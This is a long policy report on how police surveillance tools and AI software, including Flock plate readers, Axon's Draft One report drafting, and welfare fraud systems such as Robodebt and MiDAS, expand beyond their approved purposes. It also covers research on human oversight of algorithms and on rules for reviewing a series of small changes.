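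These uses required no new equipment and, as far as the logs show, no new approval. They may still be lawful, and a department may be able to justify some of them. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, said they had searched only when they suspected parents of filing false forms, which can be a felony there. But a city council that hears about kidnappings and car theft before it votes on cameras has little reason to ask about school enrolment.

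The logs don't reliably show how common each use is. A North Carolina police chief told EFF that an officer who typed "Employment Background" was actually investigating a possible violation of a protective order. Vague entries are a bigger problem. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams wrote in City Journal that officers in one Missouri city explained 85 percent of their searches with a single word and tied fewer than 3 percent to a criminal case. A contested search labelled "investigation" is therefore harder to find than a similar one that the officer described candidly.

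### Searches for immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was interested in license plate data well before Flock dominated the market. Stanley (2025), in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, recalled that the ACLU of Northern California had described in 2019 how ICE was using a system run by Motorola, a Flock competitor. Flock's national network gave ICE another way to get this data, although ICE had no contract with Flock.

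In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local and state police had made more than 4,000 searches of the network for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. The searches appeared in logs that researchers had obtained for cameras in Danville, Illinois, which also recorded searches by police elsewhere in the country. Officers had entered reasons such as "ICE" and "illegal immigration". Some searches mentioning ICE dated from the Biden administration, but all those that gave "immigration" as the reason came after President Trump took office in January 2025, as a change in federal policy altered how police used the existing cameras.

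Police can legally help ICE in many places, and more than 2,300 departments were doing so in some form by August 2026, according to *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026). But Washington State bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. Sharing camera access nationally undermines such a rule because an officer in a state that allows these searches can search cameras in a state that does not.

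The University of Washington researchers reviewed Flock records from across the state and identified three ways federal agents got access to the data. At least eight local agencies had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it to. Local officers also sometimes ran searches on behalf of federal agents. On May 23, 2025, for example, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office entered "ICE" as the reason for two searches, which covered 89 networks. The researchers concluded that this almost certainly broke state law.

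How the Border Patrol gained access to those ten departments' data remains unclear. The departments may have checked the national sharing box without understanding what it did, or Flock may have opened the network to the agency. In June 2025, Flock's chief executive had called sharing "a local decision", not Flock's. Two months later, after journalists in Colorado found similar searches there, Flock disclosed a pilot program with the Border Patrol's parent agency and admitted it had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". A spokesperson later told NPR that Flock had never opted an agency into sharing. But according to a clarification to that story, NHPR's *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (2025), Flock had told San Diego officials in June that it had mistakenly made their police data available to other California departments.

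Police can also bring immigration enforcement into the system by adding data. An FBI database supplies local agencies with hot lists on topics such as stolen vehicles and missing people. One of these lists, "Immigration Violator", contains only records that ICE enters, some based on warrants that no judge has reviewed. Once an administrator selects it from a drop-down menu, the department's cameras alert officers when a listed car passes. Flock told EFF that ICE receives no alert, though the local agency may choose to call ICE. EFF requested records from agencies around the country, and of the 13 that had replied by June 2026, some had switched the list on and others had left it off. The police in Sparks, Nevada, were using it even though their public web page listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

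Agencies other than city police also run these searches. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reported dozens of lookups by officers who usually work on conservation and boating. In Texas, police searched data from school districts' cameras for immigration cases, according to Piedmont Exedra's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026). Several police leaders confirmed doing so to help the Department of Homeland Security.

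Immigration is the best documented contested use, but not the only one. In May 2025, a Texas sheriff's officer searched the national network for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in two cities in Washington State, where the law protects abortion. EFF also found hundreds of searches connected to protests, at least 38 of them by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma. These are a tiny share of the 12 million searches, but someone deciding whether to attend a demonstration may care more that police look up protesters' cars than about the percentage.

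### New features and the company's safeguards

*Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (Hively, 2026) reports that Flock's systems now track pedestrians as well as vehicles, collect drone footage, and feed the data into databases that police can search with AI. Officers can search by typing a description instead of a plate number. EFF has criticised the company's move into detecting voices. Flock owns the cameras and customers subscribe to the service, so the company can add software functions without a city buying new cameras.

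Council members may struggle to find out what a subscription already includes. In April 2026, a council member in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, asked whether Flock's system could produce a heat map of where a vehicle had been. The company's chief information security officer answered that it did not create "a pattern or heat map of an individual's movement". *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (Marlow and Stanley, 2026) cites this answer as one of the company's false statements to officials. Marlow and Stanley write for the ACLU, which opposes the network, but the University of Washington researchers, relying on a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, also list features for analysing patterns of movement and mapping information.

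Flock's main defence is that its customers control who sees their data and can check every search. It gives departments monthly logs and lets them publish some of their settings. After the Border Patrol disclosures, it put federal agencies in a separate category and excluded them from statewide and national searches. In August 2026 it introduced further auditing controls (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). The company also sells a tool that flags suspicious searches, and one Georgia department fired five officers after using it.

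Such controls can catch an officer who stalks a former partner, which is plainly forbidden. Lartey reported that by August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of unauthorised searches, many of that kind. The controls are less useful against searches the department approves of, such as residency checks. They also depend on someone reviewing the logs. When the University of Washington researchers asked for logs, Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the reports, and five other cities argued that they did not have to release logs they had not reviewed.

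### What the cameras contribute to investigations

Police keep finding uses for these tools partly because they work, at least in some cases. San Diego's police said that streetlight video was crucial in about 40 percent of the investigations in which they had viewed it by August 2019, and that it had helped them solve more than 100 crimes by January 2020. Some examples are persuasive, such as the footage that established who had run a red light in a fatal crash and the footage that cleared Hernandez of murder. However, the department picked the examples and made the estimate itself. It did not compare similar cases in places without cameras, so nobody can tell from its figures how many of those crimes detectives would have solved anyway.

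Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway* credits the company's technology with helping to solve 10 percent of reported crime in the United States, or 700,000 crimes a year. Flock employees carried out the study under the oversight of two academics, one of whom has since questioned how it was done, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*.

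Independent studies have produced weaker results. Two randomised experiments with readers on patrol cars, both more than a decade old, found no fall in car theft, although the one in Arizona led to more arrests and recovered vehicles. A 2019 study of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina, found that police solved more car thefts and robberies where there were more cameras, but the Reason Foundation's review notes that the difference could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for differences between cases. In Atlantic City, shootings and thefts fell after the camera network grew, but the city had started another crime program in the same month.

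The best evidence so far comes from a 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, which compared 216 agencies that installed fixed readers with about 1,800 agencies of similar size that did not. Car theft fell by about 11 percent in the year after installation, relative to the comparison group. Other property crime did not fall as much, so a general drop in crime is a less likely explanation. Police solved about 16 percent more car thefts, but that rise began before the cameras went live, so the cameras cannot account for all of the increase. The share of stolen vehicles that police recovered did not change. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not pay for the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

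An 11 percent fall in car theft, the original target of plate readers, is a real benefit that a council could reasonably pay for. The study did not examine violent crime, and none of this research measures what a department gains by sharing its data with thousands of others or by searching that data for reasons unrelated to crime. Atlanta has a network of more than 28,000 cameras, but the share of crimes that its police solve has not risen, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta's network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). That comparison is crude, since the share might have fallen without the cameras, but it does not support the idea that adding cameras and connections keeps increasing the benefit.

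### Tools that kept to their purpose

Plate reader records from Washington State suggest that function creep depends partly on how agencies configure their equipment. The University of Washington researchers found no Border Patrol or other immigration searches in the logs of the Mount Vernon police, the Olympia police and the Kittitas County Sheriff's Office. They suggest that these three agencies shared their data only with agencies in the state.

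The explanation is only partly convincing. The report's appendix shows that Kittitas County shared data with organisations outside Washington, and its logs covered a single month. Renton and Prosser listed no outside organisations, yet the Border Patrol searched their cameras. A department that wants to keep its data within the state therefore has to check its logs as well as its sharing list.

State officials can narrow a tool's use too. In September 2026, Missouri Governor Mike Kehoe ordered police to state a "legitimate purpose" for each plate search, audit searches monthly and delete records after 30 days unless they are needed for an active investigation. The deletion rule limits how far back anyone can look, whatever the reason. The purpose rule will restrict searches less if each department decides what is legitimate, since Buford's school district would presumably say its residency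 checks qualify.

Portland, Oregon, is the closest comparison to San Diego. It used the same General Electric hardware and software, but only for city planning, and it did not retain video, so police had no stored footage to request. This account comes from a November 2019 memo by San Diego's city attorney, who was defending the streetlight contract at the time, and it covers Portland's practice only up to that date. The city attorney wrote that San Diego could also stop retaining video by setting the storage time to zero, at no cost under the contract. By then, San Diego police had used the footage in more than 160 investigations, and the city kept storing it until the mayor ordered a shutdown in September 2020.

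## How software moves from keeping records to shaping decisions

San Diego's streetlights stored video, and detectives decided what it showed. Newer police software does part of the interpreting. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Some forces are already testing such tools.

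The tasks cover most degrees of delegation. Software that transcribes an interview keeps a record, although the transcript may contain errors. Software that looks through video for a "person on a bicycle" searches, and software that suggests questions for a witness recommends. Software that writes the witness's statement sets a default. Calder and colleagues describe how such a default could alter a case. If the software adds a detail, prosecutors may charge someone on evidence that was too weak, or defence lawyers who spot the addition may use it to cast doubt on a reliable witness.

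In the United States, this kind of default has spread furthest in police reports. Officers in New Jersey towns including Mount Holly and Eastampton rely on AI to draft them, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found a small but growing number of Michigan departments doing the same. A police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, explains that the report influences whether a court finds probable cause, whether a defendant stays in jail before trial and what plea bargain is reached.

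### From body camera to signature

The leading product is Axon's Draft One, which Chula Vista bought in 2025. When an officer stops recording, the body camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft report. The officer chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length of up to about 800 words. The officer can also dictate or type further details for the software to include.

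A language model then writes the narrative, normally in the first person, as if the officer had written it. Where the audio lacks a necessary fact, the model leaves a bracketed blank. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement that the report is accurate and that they are willing to testify to it. The report then goes into the department's records, usually after a supervisor approves it.

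The software works from sound alone, so it can't include anything that nobody said. In its *Draft One User Guide* (2026), Axon tells officers to add what they saw and advises them to narrate events aloud at the scene. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for justice professionals, that what an officer sees, such as a suspect's sweating or wandering gaze, may reveal more than the suspect's words, especially when the suspect is lying.

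Axon offers several safeguards but leaves most choices to each department. By default, Draft One doesn't write about felonies or arrests, but a department can lift either restriction. A department can require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words, though moving words around counts as changing them. It can also set the software to insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they can submit the report. These sentences catch officers who don't read the draft at all, but they are much easier to notice than a plausible mistake, such as treating a suspect's "yeah" as a confession when it only meant "I'm listening".

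### What remains of the draft

In July 2025, an EFF investigation found that Axon's Draft One discarded the AI's draft as soon as the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A judge who wanted to know which words the software wrote had to rely on the officer's memory.

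Some departments could not identify which reports the software had drafted. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months by searching for a sentence it required to disclose the use of AI. Axon tracked which reports involved Draft One and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a records request.

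California responded with SB 524, a law that took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 524*, every report that AI wrote in whole or in part must disclose that fact and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. The law bars vendors from selling or sharing the data, though they may use it for "system refinement".

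EFF had pointed out that Draft One could not comply with the bill. Axon then announced an option to save first drafts, planned for December 2025, and cited new legislation. The option is off by default, so departments that don't turn it on may still lose the first draft.

| Material | Does Draft One keep it? | Must a California agency keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the user and the recordings | Yes, in a log | Yes |
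| Details the officer spoke or typed in for the draft | No, the log notes only that there were some | No |
| First AI draft | Only if the agency turns this on | Yes |
| Edited versions before the final report | No | No |
| Axon's instructions to the model | Agencies cannot see them | No |

A defence lawyer who has both the first draft and the final report can see what the officer changed. But in the second row of the table, where a false detail appears in the first draft and not in the recording, no record shows whether the officer dictated it or the model generated it. Ian Adams, who led the main trial of Draft One, says on the podcast that he thinks someone outside the company should be able to inspect its hidden instructions, because they help determine what a legal document contains.

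Other states require less or have yet to decide. Utah requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification but, according to EFF, does not require police to keep the draft. New York legislators were still considering rules in late November 2026 (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*). Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have gone further than any of these laws by refusing to accept AI-assisted police narratives.

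CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a guide for police leaders, treats the California signature as a way to preserve the officer's responsibility. The signature settles who is to blame for a false report, but it doesn't show whether the officer read the draft closely enough to find the error.

### Time saved and accuracy lost

Axon promoted Draft One in 2024 with a customer's estimate that officers spent 82 percent less time writing reports. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the software saved time in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. They found no significant difference. They had designed the trial to detect a saving of ten minutes on reports that had averaged about 55, so they could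 have missed a smaller one. But a comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year found no saving either.

Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, said that reports took eight minutes with Axon's Draft One software and 23 without it, according to KQED. But the comparison was not randomised, and if officers used the software mainly for simple incidents, as Axon's initial settings encourage, those reports would have been quicker to write anyway. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts took up the time saved in writing them, EFF reported.

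Adams's trial tested a 2024 model. Current models write better, but their drafts may not be quicker to check. Officers can save time by skipping the check, so a department that measures only speed may end up rewarding those who do.

When the researchers later asked the Manchester officers about Draft One, about half said it had saved them time. A department could use impressions like these, or those from Chula Vista's small trial, to justify a purchase even if nobody had worked any faster. Manchester also had measurements, and it declined to buy Draft One. Axon had quoted more than $500,000 for a package that included the software, which Adams put at 23 percent of the department's budget after payroll.

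The evidence on accuracy is more troubling, though less firm. Adams and colleagues gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports. Neither the supervisors nor the experimenters knew which reports involved AI. Supervisors rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if AI had no effect. According to the ACLU, which opposes the technology, the estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. But the supervisors found no difference in overall quality, and their ratings measure how accurate a report seemed rather than how well it matched events.

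The supervisors approved only about 22 percent of reports on first reading, so they were hardly rubber-stamping them. But they approved AI and conventional reports at the same rate, even though they rated the AI reports as less complete. They also did no better than chance at telling which reports the software had helped write. A department's supervisors can therefore be strict without filtering out the particular faults that the software introduces.

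### Dispatch and drones

Emergency dispatch leaves less time for checking. The alerts from Chula Vista's 911 software are only recommendations to the dispatcher. But if the software diverts a call it classes as non-emergency, it is acting rather than recommending, and a misclassified caller has to wait until someone discovers the mistake.

Drones could follow the same path. On the podcast, Adams said about 70 percent of American police agencies in his team's research were experimenting with drones in some way. When an officer decides to send a drone and steers it, the police delegate little to software. But if a gunshot alarm launches the drone automatically, software determines where the police look first, and the officers who follow may arrive with expectations formed by the drone's video.

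### Experiments on human review

Governments usually respond to these worries by requiring a person to approve the software's output before it takes effect. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world. He argues that people mostly can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. The rules can then do harm, because an agency may adopt a dubious system in the belief that a safeguard works when it doesn't. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt a system, and to submit that evidence to public review. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for an American federal advisory body, likewise calls a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory answer because the review "is not always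 meaningful".

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, only partly support this pessimism. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits had made them wary.

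These results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human experts. They don't show that officials check advice well, since someone may defer too much to both. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, which suggests that they deferred too much.

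Studies of officials doing their jobs are more encouraging. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in nearly 1,900 cases. They found that the assessments did not significantly improve the judge's bail decisions. But following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made, so keeping a person in charge was worthwhile.

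Staff in Allegheny County use a risk score to screen child welfare calls, and a technical fault once caused the system to display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. In a later study of the same tool, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have created a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

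Allegheny's staff could check the score against the allegations they heard and the family's records. A police supervisor usually has only the report, unless he or she watches the video. This difference in independent information seems to explain the mixed results better than any general human tendency to trust machines.

Combining people with AI does not reliably improve results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were largest on tasks that involved making decisions, while combinations tended to produce gains on creating content. Combinations also did better when the person alone outperformed the AI, presumably because such a person could tell when to ignore it. That advantage may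 shrink as the software improves.

### Arrests after wrong face recognition matches

Several checks in a row can fail when they all depend on the same output. In 2018, a thief took watches from a Detroit shop. Michigan's state police ran a blurry image from the security video through face recognition software, which suggested an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams. The document sent to detectives warned that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives put Williams's photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

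An examiner, a detective, the contractor and a magistrate all played a part before the arrest, but none had evidence independent of the image. The lineup was particularly weak because face recognition selects people who look like the suspect, so a witness who picks the same face may be reacting to that resemblance. The same sequence can mislead an actual victim. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face recognition match and a photo lineup, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

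The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after face recognition matches. In all eight cases, police had skipped basic checks that could have cleared the suspect. Of 23 departments with detailed records that the reporters examined, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence to support the match. Most of these departments had internal policies that required such evidence. Nobody knows how many correct arrests the software has led to, so the eight cases do not give an error rate, but they show that a written requirement to corroborate a match is weak protection if officers can get a warrant without meeting it.

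### Robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings

The most serious documented failures happened in welfare offices rather than police departments. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with their annual tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but where the government lacked fortnightly figures, its software divided the annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the software would record them as having hidden income while on benefits.

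Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves and could ask employers for payslips. By late 2016 the department was starting up to 20,000 cases a week and leaving recipients to prove the software wrong. About one in five people who received the first letters turned out to owe nothing once they had explained their income. The failure was wider than this figure suggests, because the government had no legal basis for raising debts from averaged income alone. A federal judge approving a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

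Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It searched for discrepancies in claimants' records and sent out questionnaires. If a claimant failed to reply in time, or gave certain answers, the system could find the person guilty of fraud without any official's involvement. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. The state later reviewed the findings that the agency had made before it stopped fully automatic decisions in 2015. Robert Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results:

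| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when officials were involved, but they still wrongly accused thousands of people. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference does not measure exactly how much the officials contributed. Even so, an agency could have kept a promise to the public that a human would review every case and still got nearly half the cases wrong.

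Neither system fits the pattern of small steps well. Michigan replaced an old computer system with a new one that made fraud findings from the start. In Australia, agencies had matched tax and welfare data for decades, and officials had sometimes averaged income in individual cases. But the decisive change was a single measure in the 2015 budget, which removed the officials' investigation and counted on the savings. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need a change in the law, but the Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to the cabinet left this out.

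Incremental delegation can explain only some of the erosion of oversight. Elected leaders approved Robodebt on false information, so a rule that caught every small software change would not have helped. Gradual change matters more in cases like Draft One or Australia's later automatic cancellations, where authority shifts to software, or stays with it, without anyone proposing that it should.

### Why control moves to whoever prepares the options

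Sudden and gradual delegation both create a principal-agent problem, in which the official is the principal, and the software and the people who configure it are the agent. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that control shifts towards the agent when approving a polished draft is easier than reconstructing the evidence behind it.

Suppose one draft in 50 contains a serious error, and a proper check takes ten minutes. An officer who checks every draft will spend more than eight hours for each error found. If better software cuts the errors to one in 500, that rises to more than 80 hours. So officers have less incentive to check as the software improves, although the remaining errors are just as harmful to the people they affect. An officer who skips a check usually loses nothing, even if the error it would have caught puts a suspect in jail for a night.

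Niu draws the argument from Chinese history. Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders quickly. Without needing to forge anything, the eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. The Home Office's tool for ranking immigration cases similarly influences what staff see. Niu proposes that such systems keep a list of the records they considered and excluded, with reasons, so that an auditor could look for patterns.

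Relying on drafts may also make officials less able to check them. On the RTI podcast, Adams argued that writing is a form of thinking, and that officers who review a report instead of writing it will probably remember less of the event. He based this on general research and his own experience as an officer, and the Manchester trial did not test memory. If he is right, the draft gradually replaces the independent memory an officer needs to correct it. He recommends that officers write notes or an outline first, let the software shape them, and then edit every sentence.

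Some of the theory's own examples also fit it poorly. Niu presents Robodebt as a system that kept the cabinet from learning of the harm. But recipients were complaining publicly by the end of 2016, and both the ombudsman and a Senate committee had examined the scheme by mid-2017. It continued until late 2019. Ministers had plenty of warning, so the better explanation is that those with the power to stop it did not want to, and making checks easier would not have changed that.

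### Niu's test across ten countries

Niu also tested whether digital administration makes AI failures less visible, using data from ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. The study measured digitisation with a United Nations index of online public services. It treated failures as visible in a country in a given year if the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, recorded at least one. Niu compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as their legal systems, could not explain the result.

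When a country's online services improved, the database was less likely to record an AI failure there the following year. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from zero to one, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the probability of any recorded failure. The estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second method gave a significant result but could use only six countries and 48 observations. Digitisation had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per million people.

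A capable administration might have no recorded failures because it hides them by handling complaints quietly or because it has fewer to hide, and even a precise result would fit both explanations. Niu acknowledges this and calls the test a plausibility probe. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to count failures in a way that does not depend on publicity, for example by auditing a random sample of decisions in each country. Michigan's review of its fraud findings was close to such an audit, and it found tens of thousands of errors that a database of news stories would have recorded as one or two incidents.

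The data also fit the theory poorly, because the database includes failures by private companies, such as accidents with self-driving cars, while Niu's argument is about officials who rely on software. A government's online tax forms are very unlikely to affect whether a newspaper reports a car crash. The study is therefore weak evidence for the principal-agent account, and the experiments and cases such as Michigan's support it better.

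### AI agents and the loss of expertise

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal, could remove many of the points where an official now gives approval. Wuttke and co-authors apply principal-agent theory to this change and identify three risks: officials may be unable to assess the software's decisions, citizens may be unable to challenge them, and the government may be unable to take the work back. They call the danger "failure-by-success" because early gains in efficiency can hide these problems until the agency depends on the system.

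They then tested public reactions in a survey experiment about the use of AI in tax, welfare and policing. Descriptions of efficiency gains raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control. Descriptions that emphasised the risks sharply lowered both. The experiment measured how people feel about delegation, so it can't show whether governments are losing control. But it suggests that people who hear mainly about efficiency will not press for oversight.

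Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, warn of a more sudden shift. Civil servants slow a leader down because thousands of them must change what they do before a new order takes effect. If AI agents replaced them, a president could redirect a welfare program or an enforcement agency with one change to the software's instructions. This scenario is hypothetical, and software can also keep an old policy running, as Australia's automatic cancellations did after the law requiring them had ended. In both cases, the people who control the software's instructions decide what it does, and legislators are usually not among them.

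Replacing staff also makes it harder to check the software that takes over their work. In *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Karanicolas notes that early government experiments with AI suffered from a lack of technical skill. He argues that American federal agencies now have the reverse problem, as they shed the people who understand the work. He recommends that agencies plan how they would retire an AI system. Such a plan is realistic only while the agency still employs people who can do the job without the system.

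## Why review misses a series of small changes

Most rules that require an agency to undergo review apply when a single event occurs, such as a purchase or a new purpose for a system. This event, called a review trigger, usually has a threshold so that councils don't have to hold a hearing on every software patch. If reviewers consider each change separately, an agency can delegate a great deal to AI through changes that each fall below the threshold.

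### An invented example

Suppose a city scores every change to its police camera system for risk, and requires a full review when one change adds more than 10 points. Over three years the police make 12 changes that add 4 points each, such as connecting some shop cameras, keeping video a little longer, letting a neighbouring force log in, and turning on a search for clothing colours. The system ends up 48 points riskier than the one the council approved, but no single change added enough points to require a full review.

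Now suppose the city adds up the points since the last full review. The total passes 10 at the third change, so the city holds a review and resets the total to zero. It does the same at the sixth, ninth and twelfth changes.

| Change | Points since the council's approval | Points since the last full review | Full review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | No |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
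| 6 | 24 | 12 | Yes |
| 9 | 36 | 12 | Yes |
| 12 | 48 | 12 | Yes |

If the council adds up the points but then looks only at the third column, it could accept 12 points four times in a row and reach 48 without ever considering that total. Each review therefore also has to look back to the original approval.

A running total holds up better when an agency understates the risk. If the police score each change at 3 points, they still face a review at every fourth change, and at 2 points they face one at every sixth. Under the first rule, a change that scores 10 or less gets no review, so the police can avoid review by splitting a 12-point project into three parts. Neither rule works if nobody reports the change.

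Real risk is much harder to score. There is no agreed unit for a loss of privacy, and the agency that wants the change usually does the scoring because it knows the tool best. The example also adds risks as if they were independent. Software that searches both street camera footage and plate reader records can show where someone spent the day, which neither source would show alone.

### How one step leads to the next

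The example treats the 12 changes as separate decisions, but an early change can make a later one more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh examined how this happens. One of his cases is a city that puts up street cameras with strict limits and later removes the limits.

The simplest mechanism is that one step lowers the cost of the next. In a hypothetical council of nine, three members want cameras with a permanent video archive, three want cameras but oppose an archive on privacy grounds, and three think cameras are a waste of money but would make full use of any the city already owned. A proposal for cameras with an archive fails, 3–6. Cameras without an archive pass, 6–3. A year later someone proposes adding the archive, which now costs very little, and it passes 6–3 because the three members who objected to the expense vote for it.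 The council has now adopted the package that six of its nine members first rejected, and it could do so only because the members who opposed an archive had voted for the cameras.

Volokh's other mechanisms involve opinion and politics. People tend to judge what is acceptable by what the law already allows. They pay little attention to small changes, and anyone who fights one risks looking like an extremist. A first step can also create a group with an interest in a second step, such as the analysts at a new crime center or the company that supplies it. If the first step works badly, its supporters may argue for stronger tools.

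Volokh described what can happen but did not measure how often it does. San Diego's streetlights fit the cost mechanism, since detectives could use video that the city was already paying to store. Portland avoided this by not keeping the video, so this kind of expansion isn't inevitable. Volokh also pointed out that people who would accept cameras with limits may vote against them because they don't trust the limits to last. A dependable rule for reviewing later steps could therefore help the police win approval for the first one.

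### The case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) defended making policy in small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He argued that officials can't list every goal and option and work out all the consequences, because they know too little and disagree about the goals. But they can compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one, watch what happens and adjust. People who disagree about what policing is for may still agree to try 20 cameras, and if the trial goes badly, the mistake is small.

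A pilot is a clear example of Lindblom's method. It works only if someone reviews the results before the next step and the city can still turn back. In a 1979 follow-up, Lindblom added that a fast series of small changes can transform policy sooner than an occasional big one. He meant to encourage reformers, but the same process can leave a city with a surveillance system it never debated.

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains why technologies get harder to change over time. When a technology is new, a government can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and other systems depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted governments to choose technologies they could reverse cheaply and to look for mistakes from the beginning, rather than try to predict everything.

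Lindblom and Collingridge are compatible up to a point. A city can learn a great deal from a pilot while the system is small, but the lessons are less useful if the city expands the system before learning them.

### Seattle's material updates

Seattle wrote a rule that covers later changes as well as the original purchase. An earlier ordinance, passed in 2013 after a dispute over a police drone, covered only equipment. Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that in 2016 the police bought Geofeedia, a tool for monitoring social media, without a review because the tool was not hardware.

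The replacement, Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 125376* (2017), also covers software and counts borrowed and donated products as acquisitions. Before acquiring a surveillance technology, a department must hold a public meeting, write a surveillance impact report and get the council's approval. The report describes what the tool does, how the department will use it and what risks it carries. Once the council approves, the department may use the tool only as the report allows.

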